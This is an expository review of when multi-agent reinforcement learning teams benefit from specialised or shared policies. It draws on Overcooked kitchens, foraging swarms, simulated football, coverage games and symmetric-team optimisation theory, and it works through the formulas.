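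For a team of agents, they divide the task into *m* subtasks. Subtask *i* takes up a share *f*(*i*) of the total time, and at most *B*ᵢ agents can work on it at once. An *N*th agent speeds up that subtask by the factor

*s*(*N*, *B*ᵢ) = min(*N*, *B*ᵢ) / min(*N* − 1, *B*ᵢ),

and speeds up the whole task by

*S*(*N*, *B*) = 1 / (*f*(1)/*s*(*N*, *B*₁) + … + *f*(*m*)/*s*(*N*, *B*_m)).

With two agents, the factor for a subtask is 2 if there is room for both and 1 otherwise. A high *S* predicts generalists, and a low *S* specialists.

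The capacity *B*ᵢ is the smaller of a resource score and a space score. The resource score counts the workstation places the subtask needs. The space score adds up, along the agent's route, how many shortest paths between points in the kitchen use each stretch of floor. A high space score therefore means congestion, but the formula treats it as a capacity. Taken literally, this gives a more congested route room for more agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues count a route in their kitchens as constrained when its score is at least 0.8. The formula makes sense if such a route has room for one agent.

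Take a soup with one onion. A cook carries the onion to the pot (4 time steps), waits for it to cook (10), brings a bowl to the pot (3) and carries the soup to the serving counter (3). One cook who does all this in order needs 20 time steps, so the shares are 0.2, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15. Suppose there is one pot but plenty of everything else. A second cook cannot speed up the cooking but halves the time for the other three subtasks:

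*S* = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33.

| Kitchen | *S* for two cooks | Time steps per soup |
|---|---|---|
| Two pots, open floor | 2 | 10 |
| One pot, open floor | 1.33 | 15 |
| One pot, reached by a single-file passage | 1 | 20 |

A low *S* means that a second generalist adds little, but it does not give the output of two specialists because the formula has no term for them. Suppose the serving counter in the one-pot kitchen with an open floor is within three steps of both the onions and the bowls. One specialist loads onions, and the other fetches bowls and serves. Each can prepare for the next soup while the current one cooks, so they deliver a soup about every 10 steps, which is the pot's maximum rate.

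Two generalists can match them by taking turns. While the first cook's soup is in the pot, that cook fetches a bowl and the second fetches an onion. When the first takes the soup out, the second loads the pot, and they swap jobs. They too deliver a soup about every 10 steps, rather than every 15. The formula doesn't account for this because Amdahl's law assumes that subtasks never overlap, a limitation that Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge.

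### What trained cooks did

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the prediction in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents deliver soups for a shared reward. They built 3,200 kitchens by varying the floor plan (14 options), the recipe (five options) and the number of workstations. In each kitchen, they ran training five times, using a separate network for each agent, and kept the run with the highest reward.

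To measure specialisation, they compared how often each cook performed seven actions, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two cooks' action frequencies and *M* is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½*D*(*P*₁‖*M*) + ½*D*(*P*₂‖*M*),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 if both cooks perform the actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no action in common.

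The JSD was at least 0.5 in 74.9% of the kitchens. It averaged 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, and it rose from 0.61 in kitchens with few spatial bottlenecks to 0.86 in those with many. Within a floor plan, the correlation between *S* and the JSD averaged about −0.49, so the cooks did specialise more where the formula predicted a smaller speed-up. On three of the 14 plans, the correlation was weaker (−0.24 to −0.31) and not statistically significant.

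The formula was also poor at picking out individual generalist pairs. A classifier that used only *S* labelled 74.2% of cases correctly, about as many as it would have by always answering "specialist". When it answered "generalist", it was right 46% of the time. (Mieczkowski and colleagues weighted the two classes equally, which can lower overall accuracy.)

Larger kitchens also had more specialists, even after allowing for bottlenecks. A second experiment therefore used six layouts of the same size, 5 by 5 squares. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the classifier's accuracy rose to 90.9%. Most of the effect of space came from one layout with a long divider, where the JSD averaged 0.75, compared with averages between 0.30 and 0.40 in the other five.

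The third experiment enlarged the kitchen without changing the best strategy. For three-onion soup, that strategy was for both cooks to do everything. From the smallest kitchen to the largest, the average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7 and the average JSD rose from 0.31 to 0.75. Adding only squares outside the area that the cooks explored also lowered the reward, to 6.5. Since the best attainable return stayed the same, the lost reward is a learning shortfall. The cooks in the large kitchens specialised because learning had become harder, and they earned less than generalists could have. With one-onion soup, the reward did not reliably fall as the kitchen grew.

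None of these experiments included a team with a shared policy, so they do not measure the heterogeneity gain. They show which behaviour emerges from training in different kitchens, and the third shows that this behaviour does not always earn the most reward.

The formula also cannot predict that an extra agent will make things worse, because *S* is never below 1, yet real teams can do worse than a single agent. The Decoder reports that in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams of language-model agents beat a single agent by 57 to 81% on a financial analysis task that divides easily. On Minecraft planning tasks, where each crafting step changes the inventory that later steps need, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. These results concern the number of agents, which is what *S* measures, not whether the agents should specialise.

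Agents can also behave differently without dividing the work usefully. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), two language-model agents learned to play an Overcooked layout in which each could reach every resource. One chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also did all the later steps, while the other waited 72% of the time. The pair earned a high reward without ever handing over an item.

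The same work includes Cleanup, an environment where apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, so an agent that picks no apples can still raise the team's reward. Of seven agents with separately trained weights, three picked 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and picked none, and one barely moved. This division of labor disappeared when the agents had to write out coordinates instead of choosing from a menu of options, so separate weights were not enough to produce it.

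### Collisions in a foraging swarm

*Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (Kaminka and Douchan, 2025) studies robots that search for items and carry them home. The swarm's reward is the total number of items collected, which by itself favours neither specialists nor generalists, so any advantage from heterogeneity has to come from how the robots get in each other's way.

They divide each robot's time into avoidance time *A*, which it spends dealing with a collision, and program time *P*, which it spends foraging. Suppose a robot gains α per unit of program time and pays a running cost of β per unit of any time. Over a run of length *T*, *n* robots have *nT* units of time between them, so together they earn

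α(*nT* − total *A*) − β*nT* = (α − β)*nT* − α × total *A*.

The swarm loses the same amount from each unit of avoidance time, whichever robot spends it. But a robot that minimises only its own share of avoidance time, *A*/(*A* + *P*), can increase the swarm's total. Near the home base, for example, a robot carrying an item may save itself time by pushing in when it should let the robots inside get out first.

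Kaminka and Douchan therefore score each robot by its marginal contribution. They add up the avoidance shares of all the robots and subtract what the sum would be if that robot were absent. The robot tries to minimize this difference. Its actions do not affect the second sum, so an action that lowers the difference lowers the swarm's total by the same amount. In practice, a robot cannot observe the others' delays, so it has to estimate its effect on them from its own past collisions.

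The clearest evidence that a mixed swarm can outperform a uniform one comes from robots that were not trained, so a failure to learn cannot explain the difference. In a simulated warehouse, 20 robots used the same evasive manoeuvre after a collision, some for 20 milliseconds and others for 2,000. Kaminka and Douchan set the proportions by hand. The swarm did best when roughly 30 to 50% of the robots used the short version, and worst when all of them used the same version.

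The robots do not need separate policies to benefit from mixing the two durations. In another version of the test, every robot chose between the durations at random after each collision, with the same probabilities. Kaminka and Douchan call this swarm heterogeneous too, although all its robots run one shared random policy. It also did best when the shorter duration made up about 30 to 50% of choices, and it outperformed both uniform swarms.

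Whether a mixture of behaviours helps also depends on the number of robots. On a 150 by 80 cm table, four small physical robots collected the most items when all used the same manoeuvre. Eight robots did best after learning a mixture in which about half used each manoeuvre. Collisions are more frequent with more robots in the same space, which may be why the mixture helped only in the larger group.

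The evidence for the marginal-contribution reward is less consistent. In the simulator, robots trained with ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, did best when each minimised only its own avoidance share. Rewarding robots with an estimate of their marginal contribution gave better results only with a continuous-time version of Q-learning.

### Football against a programmed team

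In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini and colleagues controlled how much teammates' policies differed by fixing the average distance between the actions that different agents would take on the same observation. The main comparison team had a distance of 0, meaning its agents shared a policy. The researchers also trained separate policies with no fixed distance.

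The football teams learned against programmed opponents that became stronger during training. A score of 1 means the learning team scored in every match, and −1 means its opponents did. In two-a-side games without a kicking action, a distance of 0.2 worked best, while 0.1 and 0.5 did worse. The shared-policy players often chased the ball together, which left nobody to defend when they lost it.

In five-a-side games without kicking, teams with a controlled distance averaged about 1 and shared-policy teams averaged 0.75, but the best shared-policy team also reached about 1, the highest possible score. The policy gain against these opponents was therefore close to zero. The 0.25 gap in averages reflects how reliably training found a good policy, judged from three runs of each kind. Teams with unrestricted separate policies failed to solve the five-a-side task, which was also a training failure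 because those policies could have represented what the controlled teams learned.

Bettini and colleagues then had the best team of each kind play the other 10,000 times. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches and lost or drew the rest. Neither team had met such an opponent before, and Bettini and colleagues suggest that the diverse team coped better because it had seen more varied play in training. The contest compares two particular trained teams, so it does not show what the best shared policy could achieve.

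They also argue that a shared policy cannot produce a goalkeeper, because its agents must act alike when they see the same thing. But a shared policy could include the rule "stay in goal if you are the player closest to it". Reserving the job for one particular player, wherever that player was, would require a label or some other lasting difference between the players.

A lasting role like this is more useful when the players have different bodies. In another experiment, the team had a large, slow goalkeeper, defenders of average size and speed, and small, fast attackers. The players' observations did not include their size or top speed. Bettini and colleagues trained the players in a fixed formation, then lined them up in random order. The diverse team kept its roles, but the shared-policy players all followed the same strategy. The shared policy had been inferring each player's role from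 its starting position, whereas each separate policy had learned to control one particular body. Separate policies may raise the best attainable return here, because their weights supply information missing from the observations. Telling each player its body type would give a shared policy the same information.

### Four corridors and a chase

To study exploration, Bettini and colleagues put four agents where four corridors of different lengths meet, with food at the end of each. The team earns 1 for each item of food, however many agents reach it. Agents see only the 3-by-3 block of squares around them and do not know their absolute position. At the start, all four have the same empty view.

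A deterministic shared policy sends all the agents down the same corridor. If each agent could pick a corridor at random, remember its choice and have time for only that one, the team would find 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.73 items on average. The agents' networks had no memory, so they could not keep to such a choice. Separate policies do raise the best attainable return above what these memoryless agents could reach with a shared policy.

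Bettini and colleagues also trained a shared policy with agent labels, which can in principle send each agent down a different corridor. It learned more slowly and earned less reward than the teams with a high minimum distance between policies, the only teams to find all the food. Enforced diversity therefore helped, compared with the labelled team, by making a good policy easier to find.

In one game, two agents chase a third and earn 1 for every time step in which they touch it. Shared policies and unrestricted separate policies earned similar rewards, and both led the chasers to run straight at their target. The distance between the unrestricted policies settled at 0.3. When Bettini and colleagues set it to 0.6, the reward almost doubled, as one agent learned to cut off the target's escape while the other pursued it. Unrestricted policies could have done this too, but they did not learn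 it in training.

### A passage that narrows

The experiment on disturbances used two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid link, that had to pass through two gaps in a wall. The robots either shared a policy or had separate ones. At first, either robot fitted through either gap. After 100 training iterations, one gap narrowed so that only the smaller robot fitted, and the success rate fell to about 50% with both shared and separate policies. The robots with separate policies learned to send the larger one through the wider gap. Those with a shared policy did not recover until the narrowed gap widened again at iteration 700. When it narrowed once more at iteration 900, the success rate fell back to about 50% with the shared policy but did not drop with separate policies.

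The observations explain much of this result. They included neither the size of the robots nor the size of the gaps, so a shared policy could not tell which robot it was controlling. It could choose the correct gap about half the time by chance, which matches its success rate. Each separate policy always controlled the same robot, so it could learn which gap to take if the observations listed the gaps in a fixed order. Diversity therefore raised the best attainable return in this task, but adding a robot label or a size reading to the observations might have done the same for a shared policy.

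The robots also did not need to unlearn the solution between disturbances, because sending the larger robot through its usual gap still worked when both gaps were wide. The test shows that they retained a skill for a disturbance they had already faced, but it did not include an unfamiliar one.

Specialisation can make a team more vulnerable to the loss of an agent. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review that generally finds mixed swarms more resilient, notes that losing a specialist can remove a whole capability. Teams can limit the damage if another agent can take over the role. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held underground, four-legged robots with different sensors partly made up for the loss of flying scouts.

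## What a team with one shared policy can and cannot do

The robots in the narrowing passage needed separate policies partly because they could not observe their own size. The policy gain therefore depends on the information a shared policy receives as well as on the reward.

Suppose four identical agents face four tasks, and each must choose one task without seeing the others' choices. The reward could be 1 if the team covers all four tasks and 0 otherwise, or it could be the share of tasks covered. With separate policies, the team can earn 1 under either reward by sending one agent to each task. The table gives the highest expected return of a shared policy and the policy gain that remains. The agents may randomise in every row except the first.

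| What the shared policy can use | Return, all tasks must be covered | Policy gain | Return, share of tasks covered | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed choice | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Private randomness | 0.094 | 0.906 | 0.684 | 0.316 |
| Differing observations | 0.094 to 1 | 0 to 0.906 | 0.684 to 1 | 0 to 0.316 |
| A different label for each agent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random numbers that agents exchange | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

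When the shared policy makes a fixed choice and the agents have nothing to observe, all four go to the same task, so they always cover a quarter of the tasks. The policy gains then equal the allocation gains, because an allocation is also a fixed choice.

### Private randomness

Now let each agent pick task *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, independently of the others. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign four agents to four different tasks, and each has probability *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄. This product is largest when all four probabilities are 1/4, so the team covers every task with probability at most

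4!/4⁴ = 24/256 ≈ 0.094.

The second reward gives partial credit for the share of tasks covered. Task *j* stays empty with probability (1 − *p*ⱼ)⁴, so the expected share covered is 1 minus the average of these four probabilities. Since (1 − *p*)⁴ is convex, equal probabilities again maximize the expected reward, which is then 1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.684.

The two rewards grow further apart in larger teams. With eight agents and eight tasks, random choices cover every task with probability 0.0024, but they cover 66% of the tasks on average. That share stays above 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, however large the team is.

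Randomness works much better when there are more agents than tasks. If eleven agents choose between two tasks by tossing fair coins, they miss a task only when all eleven tosses come out the same, which has probability 2/2¹¹ ≈ 0.001. The policy gain is therefore about 0.001, so agents that could toss coins would have almost no use for separate policies. The allocation gain is still 1. Amir and colleagues trained teams of this size and measured a gain of 1.0. With four agents and four tasks, they measured 1.0 and 0.75 for the two rewards in the table. All three results match the allocation gains, probably because the evaluation took each policy's most probable action, as in the coverage game.

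Random choices can also help agents that can divide their effort. Suppose a task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the reward is the mean score over four tasks. Four agents using the same fixed split earn 0.25. If each agent instead puts all its effort into a random task, they earn 0.684 on average. No other shared random policy does better. Replacing a split such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) with a fair draw between the first two tasks keeps the average effort on each task the same, and the expected score cannot fall because the maximum is convex. The policy gain is again 0.316, compared with an allocation gain of 0.75 and a measured gain of 0.722.

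### A reward that depends on which agents act

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a shared policy does far worse. An even number *n* of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

Separate policies can earn 1. If a shared policy chooses 0 with probability θ, each rewarded combination has *n*/2 zeros and *n*/2 ones, so the expected reward is

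*J*(θ) = 2θ^(*n*/2)(1 − θ)^(*n*/2).

This is largest when θ(1 − θ) is largest, which happens at θ = 1/2. The best return of a shared policy, divided by the best return overall, is therefore

2 × (1/2)^(*n*/2) × (1/2)^(*n*/2) = 2/2ⁿ.

For two agents this is 0.5, as in the coverage game. For ten it is 2/1024, or about 0.002.

The result depends on the reward counting only two particular assignments as good, out of the 252 ways to split ten agents five and five. If every even split counted, agents tossing fair coins would succeed with probability 252/1024 ≈ 0.246. That probability falls much more slowly as the team grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, and is still about 0.08 for 100 agents. If the reward were the size of the smaller group, ten agents tossing coins would earn an average of 3.77 out of a possible 5. So the exponential loss comes from requiring particular agents to be in each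 group, and a team that only needs an even division of labour loses much less.

Kuba and colleagues also report an experiment in support of the proposition, using two Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks in which each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot. Their algorithm learned worse policies when the agents shared parameters, and the drop in performance was greater with six agents than with two. But the experiment does not test the 2/2ⁿ calculation, because the joints have different functions and the results also reflect any failure to learn.

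The example also shows that a shared policy can do badly even when the agents are interchangeable in one sense. Swapping the two halves preserves the reward, as does reordering the agents within a half, so some symmetry takes any agent to any other. All the agents are therefore of one structural type under the definition that Wang and Lawry propose. A shared policy still does exponentially badly, because swapping just one agent from each half can turn a rewarded combination into an unrewarded one.

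Agents can also differ in structural type, meaning their place in the game, without needing different policies. Wang and Lawry describe a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the common reward is the first agent's choice. The agents are of different types because only the first affects the reward. Yet a shared policy that always chooses 1 earns the maximum, so the policy gain is zero.

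### Roles that depend on observations

Private randomness becomes more useful once agents have memory. Suppose two agents play the coverage game 100 times and see after each round whether they succeeded. They can both follow the rule "toss a coin until we choose different tasks, then keep your task". The first successful round gives them different histories, so the same rule then assigns them different tasks. Each toss succeeds half the time, so they lose one round on average and earn about 99 out of 100, compared with 50 for a shared policy without memory.

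Differences in position or movement can have the same effect. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini and colleagues give the example of two robots carrying a package. A shared network can contain one way of moving for the robot in front and another for the robot behind, and each robot's observations determine which it uses. Bettini and colleagues call this behavioural typing.

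Two robots that start with the same observations may soon receive different ones. In one simulation, a heavy and a light robot earn a reward for the highest speed in the team, minus the energy they use. The best plan is for the light robot to move and the heavy one to stay still. A shared policy makes both push at first, because both start at rest. The same force gives the light robot more speed, so their velocities differ, and the policy can then stop the slower robot. Separate policies can keep the heavy robot still from the beginning, but this increases the reward only slightly.

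This works only if the relevant difference affects something the robots observe. In another task from Bettini and colleagues, two identical robots joined by a link with an off-centre load had to pass through a gap in a wall. The load affected the robots' velocities, which they could observe, and both kinds of team solved the task.

Roles that depend on observations are vulnerable to noise. When Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations in the task with the off-centre load, teams trained with separate policies still succeeded more than 80% of the time at a noise level of 0.2, while shared-policy teams succeeded less than 40%. Noise can lower the best return a shared policy can achieve, because it hides which robot should do what. It can also make the policy harder to learn, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

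Their corridor experiment tested the problem on real robots. Two identical robots start at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one, and each must reach the other end, so one has to wait in a recess while the other passes. In simulation, separate policies learned this in about 20 training iterations and a shared policy in about 300. After training, all ten simulated test runs of each finished within 15 seconds. On the real robots, the separate policies did as well as in simulation, but only five of the ten shared-policy runs finished within 60 seconds.

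The shared policy had to use velocities to tell which robot was giving way. Real velocity estimates are noisy, so the robots kept swapping roles near the middle. They also had no memory, so they could not choose roles once and keep them. The simulation suggests that the policy gain in this task is close to zero without noise. The real-world failures show that this particular shared policy was fragile because it had trained without noise. A shared policy with memory or labels might have coped.

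When agents share a policy, seeing their teammates can matter more than having different observations from them. Amir and colleagues tested this in a navigation task where two agents do best by going to different goals. Each agent observed where the goals were relative to itself. A shared policy can send each agent to its nearer goal, but both then go to the same goal if it is nearer to both. The agents with a shared policy instead learned to head for the midpoint between the goals, and agents with separate policies earned 0.21 more reward.

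Amir and colleagues then gave the agents a sensor that measured how close their teammates were, and increased its range from 0 to 0.35. Over four training runs, the measured gain faded as the range grew, because agents with a shared policy could sense each other and choose different goals. The reward, and therefore its allocation gain, stayed the same throughout.

### Agent labels

Giving each agent a different label reduces the policy gain to zero, as in the coverage game, because a large enough shared network can then reproduce any set of separate policies. Training may still not find the best set.

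In some tasks, agents need only partial labels. In the game that Kuba and colleagues describe, giving each agent one bit that identifies its half of the team raises the best return from 2/2ⁿ to 1. In the game with four tasks, one bit could divide the agents into two pairs. If each agent in one pair picks task 1 or 2 with equal probability, and each agent in the other pair does the same with tasks 3 and 4, they cover all four tasks with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.094 without the bit.

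Fu and colleagues compared a shared policy, with and without agent labels, against separate policies in Bridge, a grid game much like the corridor task. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places, and the reward falls as they get farther from their goals. The separate policies and the labelled shared policy both reached the best possible return of −0.48 in all three training runs, while the unlabelled shared policy averaged −0.64. The measured gain from separate policies was therefore 0.16 over the shared policy without labels and zero over the one with labels.

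QMIX and QPLEX did worse still, with average returns of −1.18 and −1.48. Both use value decomposition, which learns a separate value for each agent's actions and requires the best joint action to consist of each agent's own best action. Fu and colleagues prove that such values cannot reproduce the payoffs of the coverage game. If agent 1's value for task A is higher than for task B, then "B for agent 1, A for agent 2" cannot be rated as highly as the reverse assignment. If each agent's values for the two tasks are equal, all four combinations are rated best, including the two that earn nothing.

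This limit on how accurately the method represents the payoffs applies whether or not the agents share weights, but the method may still choose well. For example, if agent 1 assigns a higher value to A and agent 2 assigns a higher value to B, they pick those actions and the team earns 1.

### Acting in turn

Agents can also avoid collisions by choosing one after another, with each seeing the earlier choices. Fu and colleagues study this in the permutation game, where *n* agents choose among *n* actions and earn 1 only if all their choices differ. The coverage game is the permutation game with *n* = 2.

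Agents that choose at the same time need fixed roles to succeed every time, with each agent always taking the same action. Suppose one agent sometimes chose A and sometimes B. Its teammates choose independently of it and must together take every action but one, so at least one of its two choices would sometimes collide with a teammate's.

Agents that act in turn can vary the assignment and still succeed. In place of independent choices, two agents have the joint probability

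π(*a*₁, *a*₂) = π(*a*₁) π(*a*₂ | *a*₁),

where the second factor lets agent 2 respond to agent 1. With four agents, the first picks any action, the second picks one of the remaining three, and so on. If they pick uniformly, each of the 24 successful assignments has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/24. Fu and colleagues trained both kinds of team on the four-agent game. The agents that acted in turn used all 24 assignments, while agents with separate policies that acted at the same time always settled on one.

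Acting in turn doesn't raise the highest possible return here, since separate policies already earn 1. Its value for a shared policy is that the single rule "choose an action nobody has taken" now works for every agent, so the policy gain is zero. The agents must be able to communicate their actions within each time step, however, and they need an order in which to act. (Updating agents one at a time during training, as Kuba and colleagues do, is a different technique and leaves the agents acting simultaneously.)

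### Random numbers that agents exchange

Choosing an order raises the original problem again. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) consider identical agents with nothing to tell them apart. If these agents all follow the same deterministic rule, communication alone cannot help. They all send the same message in the first round, so they all receive the same messages and are again in identical states. This repeats in every later round, so they end up choosing the same action. Patil and colleagues trace this argument to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof about networks of anonymous processors.

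Agents with one shared policy can divide the tasks by drawing random numbers and showing them to one another. The agent with the highest number takes the first task, the next highest takes the second, and so on. Every agent follows the same rule, and only the numbers are random. With four agents and four tasks, this covers every task unless two numbers are equal.

Ties are unlikely if the numbers are long enough. If each of *n* agents draws *k* random bits, the probability that all the numbers differ is

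(1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (*n* − 1)/2ᵏ).

For four agents, this probability is 0.094 with two bits each, the same as when they pick tasks at random. It rises to 0.977 with eight bits and 0.9999 with sixteen. Patil and colleagues prove that no rule can solve the *n*-agent game with a higher probability if these bits are the agents' only source of randomness. Agents that tie could do better by drawing again.

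Each agent needs a number of its own, because a shared policy cannot use a public signal to assign different tasks to different agents. If all agents see the same coin toss, they still have identical information, and for either result their chance of success in the coverage game is at most 0.5. A public signal does allow patterns that independent policies cannot produce, such as both agents choosing A half the time and both choosing B the other half. Wang and Lawry exclude such signals from their analysis because admitting them could change which agents count as the same type.

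Patil and colleagues built the exchange into a network they call Diamond Attention. At each time step, every agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. The network uses attention, a mechanism that sets how much each teammate's information counts, and a mask removes teammates whose numbers are lower than the agent's own. The agent with the highest number considers only itself and the tasks, while the agent with the lowest considers everyone. Agents with identical weights therefore receive different inputs, which they can use to work out different roles.

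They tested the network on the coverage game and on its three-agent version:

| Method | Two agents, most probable action | Two agents, sampled action | Three agents, most probable action | Three agents, sampled action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention without the mask | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Diamond Attention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-Agent Transformer (acts in turn) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

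MAPPO never succeeds when each agent takes its most probable action. When the agents sample their actions, it matches the highest success rate possible with private randomness, which is 3!/3³ ≈ 0.22 for three agents.

The learned rule did not extend to a larger team. Patil and colleagues trained two agents to choose among three actions, then tested the same network with three agents. Diamond Attention never succeeded, even when the agents sampled their actions, so it did worse than random choice. This is probably because two agents can avoid each other using only two of the actions, so the network never had to learn what an agent in third place should do. The Multi-Agent Transformer succeeded 44% of the time when agents sampled their actions and never when they took the most probable ones.

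The mask made little difference in a simulated task where agents collect food that reappears in random places, because their surroundings already distinguished them. It did help in a StarCraft-like game when Patil and colleagues trained a policy on a team of five units and tested it on a team of eight. The network won 49.7% of the larger battles with the mask and none without it, although the mask lowered its win rate on the training map from 100% to 83.2%. Units in a battle already see different things, so the argument about identical agents does not by itself explain why the mask helped with the larger team.

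The rule can be hard to learn even when agents exchange numbers. Five agents choosing at random among five actions all choose different ones only 5!/5⁵ ≈ 3.8% of the time, so they rarely receive a reward to learn from. Ranking the numbers would solve this game every time, but Patil and colleagues could not train Diamond Attention to solve it, even after adding intermediate rewards.

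## Why gradient learning may stay at a solution where all agents behave alike

Besides rare rewards, a zero gradient can keep agents from learning different roles. Gradient ascent changes a policy only where the gradient of the expected reward is nonzero, and that gradient can be zero at a point where all agents behave alike and receive less reward than they could.

### Two taxis at a saddle point

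*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis that choose at the same time between taking one group of passengers home and taking another group to work. Both taxis receive a reward of 2 if they choose different trips and 1 if they choose the same one. This is the coverage game with 1 added to every reward.

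Let Auto choose the work trip with probability *p* and Mobile with probability *q*. They choose different trips with probability *p* + *q* − 2*pq*, so the expected reward is

*U*(*p*, *q*) = 1 + *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

Its slope is 1 − 2*q* in the direction of *p* and 1 − 2*p* in the direction of *q*. Both slopes are zero at *p* = *q* = 1/2, where the taxis earn 1.5. Writing *p* = 1/2 + *x* and *q* = 1/2 + *y* makes the shape around this point visible, because everything else cancels:

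*U* = 1.5 − 2*xy*.

If both taxis change in the same way (*y* = *x*), the reward is 1.5 − 2*x*², which is highest at *x* = 0. If they change in opposite ways (*y* = −*x*), it is 1.5 + 2*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 0. The point *x* = *y* = 0 is therefore a saddle point, meaning that it is a maximum along one line and a minimum along another.

A shared policy can move only along the first line. Gradient ascent moves its probability to 1/2 from any starting value, and it stays there. Since no shared policy earns more than 1.5, its learning shortfall is zero, and the missing 0.5 is entirely policy gain.

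Separate policies can move along both lines. Under plain gradient ascent in continuous time,

d*x*/d*t* = −2*y* and d*y*/d*t* = −2*x*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = 2(*x* − *y*), so the difference between the taxis grows as *e*^(2*t*). Their sum *x* + *y* shrinks as *e*^(−2*t*). If the taxis start at 0.5005 and 0.4995, they specialise fully by *t* = ln(1000)/2 ≈ 3.45, which takes about 350 steps of size 0.01.

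However, if two separate networks started with identical weights and followed exact gradients, the difference between them would stay at zero and they would behave like one shared network. In practice, random starting weights and randomly sampled actions make the taxis differ slightly, and the gradient then increases the difference. This randomness cannot separate taxis that share a policy, because every update changes the policy for both.

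The growth rate depends on how the policy represents its probabilities. If each taxi has a single weight that a logistic function turns into a probability, the difference between the taxis' probabilities grows as *e*^(*t*/8) instead of *e*^(2*t*) when both are near 1/2.

Emmons and colleagues also change the rewards. In one version, Auto has a permit only for the work trip and Mobile only for the home trip, so *U* = 1 + *p* − *q*. The slope is +1 in *p* and −1 in *q* everywhere, so separate policies learn to specialise from any starting point. In another version, the groups are so large that each needs both taxis. The slopes are again zero at 1/2, but that point is now a minimum of *U* along the line *p* = *q*, where the taxis behave alike, so even a tiny disturbance makes a shared policy move away from it.

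### Changing one agent cannot help

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise the reward by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A team's best joint policy is always an equilibrium. Theorem 4.0.2 of Emmons and colleagues states that the same is true of a much weaker kind of optimum, the local symmetric optimum. At such an optimum, interchangeable agents use the same policy, possibly a random one, and no small change that keeps them alike raises the reward. Since this is an equilibrium, even a large change by one agent cannot raise the reward.

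The proof shows that if one agent could raise the expected reward by changing its behavior alone, all the agents could raise it by making a small change together. Suppose that one of *n* interchangeable agents could raise the expected reward by *g* by switching to action *a*. If all *n* agents instead take action *a* with a small probability ε and otherwise act as before, the chance that exactly one of them switches is about *n*ε, and the reward then rises by *g* on average. The chance that two or more switch is at most *n*(*n* − 1)ε²/2, so when ε is small enough, any expected loss from that case is smaller than the expected gain from a single switch. The common change would therefore raise the expected reward, which is impossible at a local symmetric optimum.

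The taxis illustrate the theorem. If Mobile tosses a fair coin, the expected reward is 1.5 whatever Auto does.

This limits what a team can gain by relaxing parameter sharing after training. Suppose engineers train a shared policy to a local optimum, give one agent its own copy of the weights and train only that copy. The reward cannot rise until at least one more agent changes. The taxis can still improve in two steps. Auto can switch to always going to work without lowering the reward, and Mobile can then earn 2 by always going home. An algorithm that drifts between equally good choices could find this solution, but the gradient does not move Auto towards the first step.

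The theorem also covers policies that depend on observations, because one "action" can be a plan for every situation. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two robots want a resource that only one can use. Each robot is equally likely to have high or low need, and knows only its own need. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. If both robots act cautiously, one gets the resource at random. If only one acts aggressively, it gets the resource. If both do, they destroy it.

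The best shared policy is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when need is high. Emmons and colleagues give its expected reward as 4.28, but this must be a mistake, because robots that are always cautious earn 5. The correct value is 5.04. With separate policies, one robot can be aggressive whenever its need is high while the other is always cautious, which earns 5.25. The policy gain is about 0.21, but neither robot could get any of it by changing only its own policy from the shared one.

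The theorem applies even when not all agents are interchangeable. Suppose four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink, and the guests at each corner can reach their own butler and the two next to it. A group of guests is worth 2 if it can reach both food and drink, 1 if it can reach only drink, and 0 without drink. If all four butlers share a policy, their best policy is to hold food with probability 0.41, which is an equilibrium with an expected total of 6.63. If each butler shares a policy only with the one opposite, the best solution is for one pair to hold food and the other to hold drink, which is also an equilibrium and totals 8.

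### When a joint change can help

At an equilibrium, two agents may still gain by changing their policies together. By Theorem 5.0.4, in a non-degenerate game, a small joint change can improve on a local symmetric optimum if and only if that optimum is not deterministic.

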